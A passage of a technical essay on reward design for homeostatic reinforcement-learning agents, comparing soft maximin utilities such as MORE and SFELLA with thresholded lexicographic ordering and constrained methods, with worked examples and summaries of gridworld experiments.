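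Juechems and Summerfield reproduce people's choices with a powered drive at intermediate exponents. Large exponents would make the agent attend only to the scarcer animal. The intermediate fit does not show that people departed from the payment rule, because a planner who follows the rule exactly should also consider the offers. Suppose a zoo has 4 lions and 5 elephants with two trials left. The first trial offers 1 lion or 6 elephants, and the second offers 6 lions or 1 elephant. Taking the lion first pays 5 and then 5, while taking the elephants first pays 4 and then 10.

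The experiment cannot show that people naturally judge their situation by its worst part, because the payment rewarded them for doing so. Participants had to track the imbalance to earn money, so a brain signal for it may reflect the task more than any general way of valuing things. Juechems and Summerfield note that lions and elephants could both be converted into money, which limits the study as evidence about separate needs. The tallies also had no set points, because extra animals never did harm. A second group paid by the total number of animals would have been a useful comparison, because if they too had favoured the scarcer animal, the preference could not have come from the payment.

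Conditioning experiments avoid the problem of payment. Juechems and Summerfield cite early studies in which animals valued a cue associated with both food and water more than an equivalent cue associated with only one of them. But summing shortfalls raised to any power above 1 predicts this. For an animal 3 units short of each, one unit of both leaves a sum of squares of 8, and two units of food alone leave 10. A sharper test would take an animal that is very thirsty and slightly hungry and offer it moist food with too little water to relieve its thirst. An animal that follows only its worst variable should not work for the food, whereas one that minimizes a sum of squares should, though less hard than for water.

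## Adding concave utilities: soft maximin

Under the worst-variable rule, an agent with two equally low stores may get no reward for restoring one of them. Soft maximin keeps the emphasis on the worst need but still counts the others. It passes each objective through a concave function, a curve that flattens as its input rises, and adds up the results. Each extra unit of an objective then adds less to the total than the one before, so a unit adds most when it goes to the lowest objective.

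The negated sum of squares is already a rule of this kind. Most published versions of soft maximin use exponentials, which steepen faster.

### How the sum finds the worst need

Let X be the level of an objective, with higher levels better, and let its utility be −exp(−X). The slope of this utility function is exp(−X). If one objective is at −3 and another at −1, the slopes are 20.1 and 2.7, so a small improvement in the worse objective adds about 7.4 times as much to total utility as the same improvement in the better one.

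For a homeostatic agent, X can be the negated deviation. With food off by x_f and water by x_w, the extra water deviation that the agent accepts for one unit less in food is

rate = exp(x_f − x_w)

The rate depends on the difference between the deviations. With powered deviations it depends on their ratio, so the two kinds of rule treat mild and severe needs differently:

| Deviations of food and water | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 8 and 4 |
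|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with squares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rate with exponentials | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |

An agent with exponential utilities has a fairly weak preference about which of two small needs it serves, but a strong preference when both needs are severe.

The exponential sum also gives a stronger learning signal than the worst-variable rule. When the agent is at the water with both stores 3 tolerances short, the worst-variable rule gives it the same reward for drinking as for standing still. The exponential sum gives it 4.5 for drinking and −4.2 for standing still.

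### MORE and the smooth minimum

Matthias Rolf proposed the exponential rule in 2020 under the name Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials, or MORE. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, give its formula for K objectives, where each X is the expected discounted total of one objective's rewards:

MORE = −(exp(−X₁) + exp(−X₂) + … + exp(−X_K))

They compare it to a softmin, or smooth minimum, a standard approximation to the smallest of several numbers:

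smooth minimum = −ln(exp(−X₁) + exp(−X₂) + … + exp(−X_K))

The two formulas rank actions identically, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action makes the same choice with either one. If S is the sum of the exponentials, MORE is −S and the smooth minimum is −ln S, and both fall whenever S rises.

S is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times that term, so the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most ln K below it, or about 1.1 with three objectives. For an agent whose food is off by 3 and water by 4, the negated smooth minimum is 4.31, while the worst-variable rule gives 4.

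A scale factor c controls how closely the rule follows the worst variable. The agent multiplies every deviation by c before taking exponentials, and dividing the logarithm by c returns the result to tolerance units:

| c | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated smooth minimum for deviations of 3 and 4 | 4.95 | 4.31 | 4.06 | 4.005 |

Halving every tolerance doubles every deviation, which has the same effect as doubling c. Scaling all the tolerances by the same factor never changes which of two states the agent prefers when deviations are raised to a power, but it can when they are exponentiated. With exponentials at c = 1, the agent prefers deviations of (5, 0, 0), with a total penalty of 147, to (4, 4, 4), with a total penalty of 161, but it prefers (4, 4, 4) when c is above about 1.1.

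Although the two formulas agree on rankings, they would give different rewards as drives. With the plain sum of exponentials, restoring a water deviation from 3 to 2 is worth 12.7 however hungry the agent is. With the logarithm, the reward per unit of water is

exp(x_w) / (exp(x_f) + exp(x_w))

This is water's share of the sum, so thirst raises the reward for water and hunger lowers it. With food on target, the same unit of water is worth 0.92, and the last unit before the set point is worth 0.62. If food is off by 4, the 0.92 falls to 0.19. The logarithmic drive therefore produces both the deprivation effect and the cross-inhibition that Keramati and Gutkin wanted from their exponents. It also keeps rewards small, as taking a root does for high powers.

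### Four variations on the exponential

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) proposes four further functions: exponential loss aversion (ELA), linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA), split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) and squared error based alignment (SEBA).

| Function | Utility of an objective at level X |
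|---|---|
| MORE | −exp(−X) |
| ELA | 1 − exp(−X) |
| LELA | 1 + X − exp(−X) |
| SFELLA | ln(X + 1) if X is above 0, otherwise 1 − exp(−X) |
| SEBA | X for a performance objective; −X² for an alignment objective, whose X is never above 0 |

"Loss aversion" here means that a loss lowers the total by more than an equal gain raises it. SEBA distinguishes between performance objectives, which measure progress on a task, and alignment objectives, which measure something the agent should not disturb. The other functions treat all objectives alike.

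ELA is MORE with a constant added so that a level of zero has a utility of zero. Smith and his co-authors wanted the sign of the total to show whether an action is better than doing nothing. The constant cannot change which action scores highest, and when they later ran both agents in the same world, the agents behaved identically.

The functions differ most in how they treat gains. Suppose two objectives are at zero, and an action would lower one of them by 1 and raise the other. The action increases a plain sum if the gain exceeds 1. It increases the LELA total if the gain exceeds about 1.9, and the SFELLA total if the gain exceeds about 4.6. It always decreases the ELA total, because the loss subtracts 1.72 and a gain in a single objective adds at most 1.

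The worst-variable rule would refuse too, and Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) give this as a reason to soften it in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. With dozens of objectives, nearly every action makes something worse, so doing nothing would usually score best. Homeostatic agents are less prone to this inaction because their stores run down even when they do nothing.

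### The functions at a set point

A negated deviation is zero at the set point and negative everywhere else. SFELLA's logarithm applies only above zero, so an agent with nothing but homeostatic variables never uses it, and SFELLA reduces to ELA. MORE differs from ELA only by its constant. SEBA's alignment part becomes the sum of squares from Keramati and Gutkin's family, with n = 2 and m = 1, and Smith and colleagues name the negated distance from a homeostatic set point as one of the measures it suits. Five functions therefore come down to three penalties:

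| Deviation | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA and SFELLA: exp(x) − 1 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 19.1 | 147 |
| LELA: exp(x) − 1 + x | 0.21 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 152 |
| SEBA: x² | 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

The exponential penalty is steeper than the square far from the set point, but it has a slope of 1 at the set point itself, where the square is flat. An agent with exponential utilities therefore corrects trivial errors. If the effort penalty is 0.5 per tolerance corrected, this agent will remove every deviation, while an agent with squared deviations will stop at 0.25 tolerances. With a noisy sensor, the exponential agent would also keep responding to errors caused only by the noise.

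A penalty-free zone around the set point prevents this. Another remedy is to subtract the linear part, giving exp(x) − 1 − x, which is 0.005 at a deviation of 0.1 but still 16.1 at a deviation of 3.

The steepness also changes the sacrifice limit, which is how far the agent will let one need slip to put the rest on target. For N needs that are each off by a, it becomes

limit = ln(1 + N(exp(a) − 1))

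For 16 needs, the limits are:

| Deviation of all 16 needs | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Fourth powers | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Exponentials | 0.99 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

When the deviations are small, the exponential agent sacrifices more freely than the other agents, because an exponential is almost a straight line near zero. When they are large, the limit is about a + ln N, so with 16 needs the agent lets one slip at most 2.8 tolerances below the rest. If all the needs are off by 2, the limit is 4.6, below the fatal deviation of 6 in the earlier example, which the limit for squares exceeded.

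Exponentials also have a direct justification if the risk of death from each need grows by a constant factor per tolerance. With the tenfold growth assumed earlier, the risk is proportional to 10 to the power x, which equals exp(2.3x). A sum of exponentials with c = 2.3 is then the sum of the separate risks, apart from a constant, and this is close to the total risk while the risks are small. A designer with survival data could define each tolerance as the deviation that multiplies the risk by e, about 2.7. Without such data, the designer has to guess the steepness, which is an important choice.

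The penalty is also exponentially sensitive to errors in the tolerance. If water is 30 units short and its tolerance is 10, the penalty is 19.1. Entering a tolerance of 8 by mistake raises the penalty to 41.5, while a squared penalty would rise only from 9 to 14. Severe deviations produce very large penalties too. In the enclosure, an empty food store is 6 tolerances off and has a penalty of 402. A body temperature of 29 °C, with a tolerance of 0.5 °C, would have a penalty of 8.9 million, which could overwhelm everything else the agent is learning. The logarithmic form avoids the large numbers but leaves the ranking as sensitive to the tolerance as before.

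SFELLA also depends on where the designer puts the zero. If the designer measures each variable by its distance from a fatal limit, as with the generalized p-mean, all living states are above zero. For MORE and ELA, moving every zero by the same amount does not change how states are ranked, because it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor. SFELLA, however, would switch to its logarithm and become much gentler. With a fatal deviation of 6, it scores deviations of (5, 0, 0) at 4.6 and (4, 4, 4) at 3.3, so the state with one need close to death ranks well above the other. ELA also ranks that state higher at c = 1, but only narrowly.

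### Tests in four gridworlds

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four small gridworlds from earlier research on avoiding side effects. In each, the primary objective rewards finishing the task quickly, and the alignment objective penalizes disturbing the surroundings.

- In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor. While it holds both, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the two ends, and a dropped bottle breaks.
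- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it sideways takes more steps.
- In Doors, the agent can walk round in 10 moves, go through the doors and leave them open in 6, or close them behind it in 8.

The researchers scored behaviour as the primary reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor, 25 for each wall touching the box or 10 for each open door. The agents never received this score. Every agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times. For comparison, they ran an agent that added the two objectives directly and a thresholded agent, which secures a set level of the alignment objective before the primary one counts. The table gives average scores during learning, with rewards at their original scale.

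| World | Linear sum | SEBA | ELA | SFELLA | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.8 | 28.7 | 16.4 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −9.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | −15.0 | 5.3 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

SFELLA did best in Breakable Bottles and Doors because it learned faster. It made fewer mistakes during training, while the thresholded agent sometimes stalled early on. After training, both agents scored 36 in Breakable Bottles and 43 in Doors, and they were almost equal in Unbreakable Bottles. The thresholded agent did much better in Sokoban, with a final score of 40 compared with SFELLA's 4.4.

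At a set point, SFELLA reduces to ELA, which did badly in two of the four worlds. This is probably because finishing these tasks earns large positive rewards, to which ELA assigns little utility because its curve flattens above zero. This weakness would not affect a homeostatic agent, which has no positive levels. However, SFELLA's good results don't support using it for such an agent, because they probably came from the positive half of the function, which the agent would never use.

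SEBA performed poorly for a different reason. Its formula needs an alignment level whose best value is zero, such as a negated distance from a set point, but the gridworlds rewarded changes in that level. Opening a door gave −1 and closing it gave +1. The formula squares and negates these rewards, which turns both into −1, so it penalized the agent for closing the door instead of rewarding it.

A homeostatic agent that learns from drive reduction could have the same problem, because its rewards are also changes. If a designer applied ELA to the change in water level, moving one tolerance away from the set point would give a reward of −1.72 and moving back would give 0.63, whatever the level. A unit of water would then be worth no more to a very dehydrated agent than to a nearly full one. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the concave function to the deviation before the agent takes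 the difference between two steps.

### Changing the scale of the rewards

To see how much the results depended on units, Smith and colleagues multiplied either the primary or the alignment rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and trained the agents again. They expected SFELLA to handle the rescaling better than the thresholded agent, whose threshold suits only one scale.

The results supported this only in part. Going by the paper's significance marks, SFELLA was ahead in 10 of 16 cases and behind in 5 when the primary rewards were rescaled. When the alignment rewards were rescaled, SFELLA was ahead in 6 of 16 cases and behind in 2, with no reliable difference in the other 8. Thresholds also have an advantage here, because a thresholded agent is indifferent to an objective once it reaches its threshold, so an outsized reward beyond that level cannot distract it.

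Rescaling also greatly changed a single agent's results. In Sokoban, SFELLA's score during learning rose from −10.3 to 10.9 when the alignment rewards were ten times larger, enough to match the thresholded agent. The designer therefore still has to choose a scale when using a concave function. Smith and his co-authors had designed SFELLA for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, while the rewards in these worlds ranged much more widely.

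The linear sum also improved when alignment rewards were 100 times larger. Its final scores were then 36 in Breakable Bottles, 43 in Doors and 40 in Sokoban, as good as those of any other agent. The score is a weighted sum of the time taken and the damage done, so a linear agent with suitable weights pursues much the same objective. The gridworlds test whether an agent avoids side effects without careful tuning, but a score of this type cannot measure whether it protects its worst-off need.

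### Transforming rewards or totals

In these tests, the agents kept a separate estimate of each objective's expected future total and applied the concave function to the estimates when choosing an action. Smith and colleagues also tried applying the function to each reward as it arrived. With that change, SFELLA lost its lead in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors.

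They write that the two methods should lead to the same result in the long run and differ only in how quickly the agent learns. This is true only if the total consists of a single reward. Three penalties of 1 become a total penalty of 5.2 if ELA transforms each one separately and 19.1 if it transforms their sum, while a single penalty of 3 becomes 19.1 either way. The agent therefore avoids one large loss more strongly than several small ones with the same sum only if ELA transforms each reward separately.

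An agent that judges each state by its deviations is closer to the version that transforms rewards, which did worse. The comparison is inexact because the gridworld rewards were changes rather than deviations. Still, SFELLA's lead in the main experiment is only weak evidence for a homeostatic agent that applies the function to every state.

### Coarsened utilities

SFELLA may learn faster than a thresholded agent because it responds to every change in an objective, whereas the thresholded agent responds only on one side of a line. To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded one objective to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying SFELLA. A larger step makes the utility more like a staircase. The scores are again averages during learning:

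| Rounded objective | Step 0.01 | Step 1 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles, alignment | 6.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Breakable Bottles, primary | 6.5 | 6.4 | −40.4 |
| Unbreakable Bottles, alignment | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 |
| Unbreakable Bottles, primary | 27.9 | 27.8 | −8.2 |

In Breakable Bottles, the scores fell as the steps grew, which fits the explanation, but in Unbreakable Bottles, rounding the alignment objective slightly improved them. The largest step, 100, probably tests something else. Delivering both bottles earns 50 points, so this step rounds nearly every estimate of the primary objective to zero, and the agent has little reason to finish. Rounding the alignment objective to the same step hides the broken bottles from the agent, and the score of 1.4 is about what the linear sum achieved.

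The rounded agents also performed much worse than the thresholded agent in some conditions, so a threshold is not equivalent to a very coarsely rounded curve. Smith and his co-authors attribute this to the position of the steps. They had left the rounded functions' steps centred on zero, whereas the thresholded agent's single step was at a value that suited the task.

### Balancing food and drink

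The same researchers later repeated Rolf's original test of MORE, which is much closer to the problem of a homeostatic agent. The world has three tiles in a row, with food at one end, drink at the other and an empty tile between them. The stores change at every step, depending on where the agent is:

| Tile | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Empty | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 |

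A linear agent adds the two columns. A step on the food tile is then worth 0.01 and a step on the drink tile 0.002, so the agent should stay at the food. After a thousand steps there, it would have gained 100 units of food and lost 90 of drink. In the experiment, the linear agent settled on a single resource. Spending one step at the food for every five at the drink would balance the two, gaining 0.01 of each per cycle before the small loss from crossing between tiles.

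MORE and SFELLA both found a compromise. Each learned for 20,000 steps in 100 runs, and the researchers analysed the last 5,000 steps of each run. SFELLA collected slightly more food (0.98 against 0.55), equivalent to about four extra steps on the food tile. On average, MORE spent 529 steps on the food and drink tiles and SFELLA spent 538. Both agents therefore spent about nine steps in ten on the empty tile, where the stores drain slowly, so part of their balance came from staying there instead of alternating between the resources.

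These agents applied the function to totals, so they needed a record of their past rewards. A two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) shows why. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it remembers the first reward, it can always reach (4, 4), which scores −0.04 under MORE. If it does not, half the time it ends up with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which scores −1.

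In the food and drink test, older rewards counted for less in this record. An agent that relies on such a record must keep receiving rewards after training ends, as the title of the 2026 paper indicates. A homeostatic agent can measure its stores instead, as long as its sensors keep working.

Neither resource in this test had a set point, so the agents could not collect too much. The test shows that concave utilities stop an agent from abandoning one need, but it does not cover excess. Its three tiles also make balance fairly easy to learn, since the agent has few other things to do. The researchers then added a tile of gold, an open-ended objective, to the same world.

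Al-Husaini and Rolf provide the nearest thing to a replication, in two larger gridworlds of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 tiles. Their agent has an energy level and a physical health level, and a third objective, curiosity, rewards it for visiting tiles it has seldom seen. Some tiles restore energy or health and others damage them. They used a variant of MORE called C-MORE, which subtracts a constant c_k from each objective's level before taking the exponential:

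C-MORE = −(exp(−(X₁ − c₁)) + … + exp(−(X_K − c_K)))

Subtracting a constant c_k from an objective multiplies its exponential by exp(c_k). With a constant of 5 for energy and health and 0 for curiosity, each need has 148 times the weight of curiosity when all the levels are equal. Curiosity gets equal weight only when the needs are 5 units better off. Importance weights on exponentials work the same way. For example, a weight of 4 on water has the same effect as subtracting ln 4, or 1.4 tolerances, at any level of need.

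The table gives the share of time steps on which an objective's total was clearly negative, over 10 runs of 100,000 steps. In some runs, the researchers added energy and health together to make the problem easier for the linear agent.

| World | Objective | Linear sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
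| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

Both agents explored widely, but only C-MORE also kept its needs satisfied. The scale of the rewards may partly explain the gap. Curiosity can add up to 7.9 points per step, while the best tile adds 3 to each need, so a linear agent has a strong incentive to wander. C-MORE also benefited from constants that favoured the needs. Al-Husaini and Rolf note that they tried only a limited range of constants and one form of curiosity.

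Rolf also invented MORE, so this is not an independent test. Like the food and drink experiment, it has no set points, and energy and health can rise without limit and without penalty to the agent.

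## Putting needs in order with thresholds

Thresholded lexicographic ordering gives all the weight to one need at a time, whereas soft maximin always gives every need some weight. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent pursues the most important objective until that objective reaches its threshold, and only then considers the next. The method is named after the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second.

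### How the agent chooses

For each objective, the agent keeps a separate estimate of the total future reward that each action will bring. To pick an action, it

1. lowers every estimate that exceeds its threshold to the threshold itself, so that all satisfactory values count as equal;
2. keeps only the actions with the highest clipped estimate on the most important objective;
3. narrows these down by the next objective in the same way, and so on through the list;
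4. decides between any that remain by the last objective, whose estimates it does not clip.

If only one action is left at any stage, the agent takes it, and the objectives further down have no influence.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed this method in 1998. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out their version, in which the agent clips its estimates as it learns them:

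estimate = min(threshold, reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

The best estimate is taken only over the actions that the more important objectives allow. In their driving paper, Li and Czarnecki learned estimates without clipping them. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that clipping during learning adds a bias that does the most harm in neural networks.

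In 2011, Vamplew and colleagues compared the method with a weighted sum. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the thresholds did much better where the Pareto front is concave, meaning that no weights can select the good compromises, such as the even rounds between food and water. The weighted sum did better when rewards arrived during the episode and not only at its end. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) used lexicographic choice to limit an agent's side effects, so that the task counts only once the damage is within bounds.

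### A tolerance band as the threshold

For a homeostatic variable, the objective is the negated deviation from the set point, and the natural threshold is a deviation of one tolerance. Clipping treats all deviations up to that threshold as equal, so a water store with a set point of 60 and a tolerance of 10 is equally good anywhere from 50 to 70.

The next table compares pairs of states, each written as the deviations of water, food and temperature. Water has the highest priority and food the second highest, both with a threshold of 1, and temperature has the lowest.

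| State A | State B | Deciding variable | Preferred state | Sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 3, 3) | (1.1, 0, 0) | Water | A | 18.8 against 1.2 |
| (0.9, 1.2, 0) | (0.1, 1.1, 6) | Food | B | 2.3 against 37.2 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 2) | (0, 0, 2.1) | Temperature | A | 5.6 against 4.4 |

A sum of squares would reverse all three choices. In the first row, a difference of 0.2 in water outweighs three tolerances each of hunger and cold, and would outweigh thirty of each.

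The exchange rate between needs therefore jumps at the threshold. When water is 1.1 tolerances short, the agent accepts any loss of food or warmth to bring the shortfall back to 1. When water is inside the band, the agent lets it drift to the edge for even the smallest gain in food. An agent that minimizes the sum of squared deviations, 1.1 tolerances short of water and 3 short of food, would accept about 2.7 units of extra water deviation for each unit of food restored, and this rate would change smoothly as either store recovered.

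As with leximin, no single number can represent this order when readings vary continuously, so the agent has no single drive to reduce. On a grid of readings in steps of 0.1 up to 10, weights of 9,200 on water, 101 on food and 1 on temperature would reproduce the order for any two states, but adding up the weighted penalties over time would not preserve it. One step with water 0.1 tolerances further out adds 920 to the total penalty, while a hundred steps with food one tolerance further out add 10,100, so the agent would accept the thirst to avoid the larger penalty.

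Writing the order as a single reward can also reverse it. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose research ideas, scores each idea on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets, which gives the model more feedback early in training. If each criterion scores 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, and meeting a fourth primary criterion reduces this to 4. A thresholded order would instead count the secondary criteria only after the primary ones were satisfied.

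### Why the agent stalls

Strict priority for water would kill the agent in the enclosure with food, water and a lamp. The agent can leave the water with at most 70 units, reaches the food ten steps later with 60, and must turn back at once to return with 50, the bottom of the band. If it eats for even one step, it returns with 49, so it stays within reach of the water and starves. Starvation ends the run without adding any water deviation, so the water objective gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

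A wider band solves the problem. With a tolerance of 14, the agent can leave with 74 units of water, eat for eight steps and return with 46. The round takes 35 steps, including seven of drinking, and brings in 40 units of food. With a tolerance of 13, each round uses slightly more food than it supplies, so the agent still starves, but more slowly. These figures leave out trips to the lamp, which would require an even wider band.

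Random events can make the agent stall in the same way. In Breakable Bottles, any move towards the delivery point may drop a bottle and break the first threshold, while standing still does not. In some of the runs by Smith and colleagues, the thresholded agent's progress on the task levelled off around episode 2,000, and the agent caught up only around episode 4,000. They attribute this to exploratory moves early in training, which made the delivery look too risky, and say the agent got into this position less often as it explored less. That stall was temporary, but in the enclosure it would be permanent, because the best policy under the rule is to starve.

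### Rewards that arrive along the way

Thresholds on totals cause problems when rewards arrive step by step, as they do for a store that runs down. Suppose the agent may accumulate at most 10 units of water deviation in a day and has already accumulated 8. An action that will add 5 more appears to meet the threshold because its estimate covers only future deviation, but it brings the total to 13.

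Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze where reaching the goal is the most important objective and avoiding bad tiles comes second. Only the first objective gives a reward for reaching the goal. If that reward is 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an action that leads to the goal two steps later is worth 0.81. Every action except the final step therefore falls short of the threshold, and the agent heads for the goal, ignoring the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach is worth 1, so the agent has no reason ever to arrive.

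A homeostatic agent can avoid the problem with accumulated rewards if the designer builds the tolerance band into the reward. At each step, the water reward is minus the amount by which the deviation exceeds the tolerance. The total is then at most zero, so a threshold of zero never clips it. Past shortages add the same amount to every option's total, so they no longer affect the ranking. The agent first minimizes the total deviation beyond the tolerance for water, then for food, and so on.

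Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so an agent that considers food only when actions tie on a higher-priority need would almost never consider it. The usual remedy is slack, which means accepting any action whose estimate is within a small amount of the best. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference between a threshold and slack with a journey, where a threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes and slack allows a route at most 20% slower than the fastest.

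Slack adds up because the agent can use it again at every step. If each choice may give up 0.1 of the total reward for water, the loss can reach 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.99. Wray and colleagues proved that a planning method with slack finds the intended policy if the slacks are small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu write that such slacks are usually too small to express what a user wants.

If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can optimize the objectives one at a time, in order of priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a planner that finds the best value of the first objective in each state, keeps all actions within a tolerance ε of it, and optimizes the next objective over those actions. The first objective can be the highest cost at any step instead of the total, which would let a designer limit how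 thirsty an agent gets at any point on a trip. The planner then has to include the highest cost so far in the state.

### Random transitions

A threshold on an average outcome causes a further difficulty when transitions are random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that learners that use one may then miss the best policy and may even settle on a dominated one.

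Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. In their task, a trader travels from planet A to planet B and back, and can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport on each leg. The trader must return safely at least 88% of the time and, subject to that, as quickly as possible. The best policy is to fly out directly, which fails one time in ten, and return by the safe indirect route.

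The learner does not find this policy because at B it ignores the risk it ran at A. The direct flight home meets the 88% threshold on its own and is faster than the indirect one, so the learner takes it. Two direct flights together would fall below 88%, so the learner has to fly out indirectly, and the trip takes longer than necessary.

The learner found the best policy in one of 20 training runs. Its choices kept changing during training, and some runs ended with policies that missed the threshold. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, this instability disappeared, but all 20 runs settled on the same inferior policy. Noise therefore explains why the runs differed, but not why the learner failed to find the best policy.

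Two partial remedies worked on the original task. The first changed the reward for a lost ship from 0 to −1, so the learner's record of expected rewards at B included the risk taken at A. All 20 runs succeeded, but the learner failed again after the researchers inserted one more stop between the risky choice and its outcome. The second, an algorithm that also tracked average returns over all episodes, succeeded in all 20 runs too, but it needs statistics for every state the agent visits.

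A homeostatic agent faces the same difficulty if its designer tolerates some risk, for instance by requiring that water stay in its band in 88% of lives. It avoids this if its first objective is to minimize expected excess, because its choices then don't depend on how much of the permitted risk it has already used.

### Noise and the choice of threshold

A small estimation error near a threshold can cause a large loss of utility. Ding and colleagues give an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first number is below a threshold. They print the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only if it is about 8.8. If the agent overestimates the second action's first number by 0.5, that action appears to meet the threshold and have a utility of 6, so the agent prefers it to the first action, which has a utility of 5. The second action's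 true utility is −94. With a weighted sum, the utility lost can never exceed the estimation error in the weighted total.

The designer also has to set the threshold correctly. In the enclosure, the agent starves with a band of 10 units on each side and survives with a band of 14. The designer could learn this only by working out the distances and the rates of use. A very wide band is no safer, because the agent treats a nearly empty water store as satisfactory until the level crosses the edge of the band. If the agent can observe its stores, it should at least plan to reach the water before then.

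### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a neural network policy instead of choosing between actions by their clipped estimates. For each objective, the learner estimates a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that objective fastest. The order of priorities then limits the changes the learner can make.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed both types of method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. They also applied the methods to safety constraints and compared them with constrained learning algorithms. Tercan and Prabhu object that these methods cover only strict ordering, in which values above a threshold still count as different. This objection is weaker for a homeostatic agent whose band is part of the reward.

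Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm improves one objective at a time. When water has reached its threshold, the learner removes any part of food's gradient that would make water worse, then follows what remains. Suppose the network has two parameters, water's gradient is (1, 0) and food's is (−1, 2). The learner moves in the direction (0, 2), which improves food and leaves water unchanged if the step is very small. Real steps are larger and can still make water worse when its objective is curved. The algorithm can therefore require a direction that also improves water slightly.

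The older method fails on both mazes used to test the new algorithm. In the first maze, where the main objective was to avoid penalties on the way, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In the second, where the main objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. In a third test, the agent searched a branching tree for a fruit with the right amounts of six nutrients. The older method failed, as did the new algorithm without its extra margin, but the full algorithm succeeded with a suitable margin. The new algorithm is an improvement, but its failure rate in the mazes makes it unreliable.

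In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the direction closest to the gradient of the least important objective that harms none of the more important ones. If no such direction exists, they drop the least important objective and try again. At each training update, they also pick a random number of top-ranked objectives to work on, so that the agent keeps practising the important ones.

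Qiu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals in order of priority. After a million steps, their method completed all the objectives. The algorithm by Tercan and Prabhu stalled because it lacked suitable thresholds, and a method by Skalse and colleagues ran into the obstacle because it was sensitive to the settings of its multipliers. Careful tuning might have helped both, but the need for tuning is part of what Qiu and colleagues criticize. Without the random selection, Qiu and colleagues' method put the less important goal ahead of the more important one.

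The method also assumes a fixed order of priorities, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. An animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes cold has no such order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies lexicographic ordering to distillation, in which one model learns from another.

### Constraints with a learned price

A designer can choose one objective to maximize and put limits on the rest, instead of ranking all of them. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total of each cost below a limit. For a homeostatic agent, one cost could be how far its water level is outside the tolerated range.

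A common way to solve such a problem uses a multiplier, a price λ on the cost:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × cost

The learner raises λ while the cost exceeds its limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit, so the designer has to set the limit but not λ. Because λ is finite at any given moment, the agent can accept a little extra thirst in exchange for enough food, and its step-by-step choices no longer jump sharply at the threshold.

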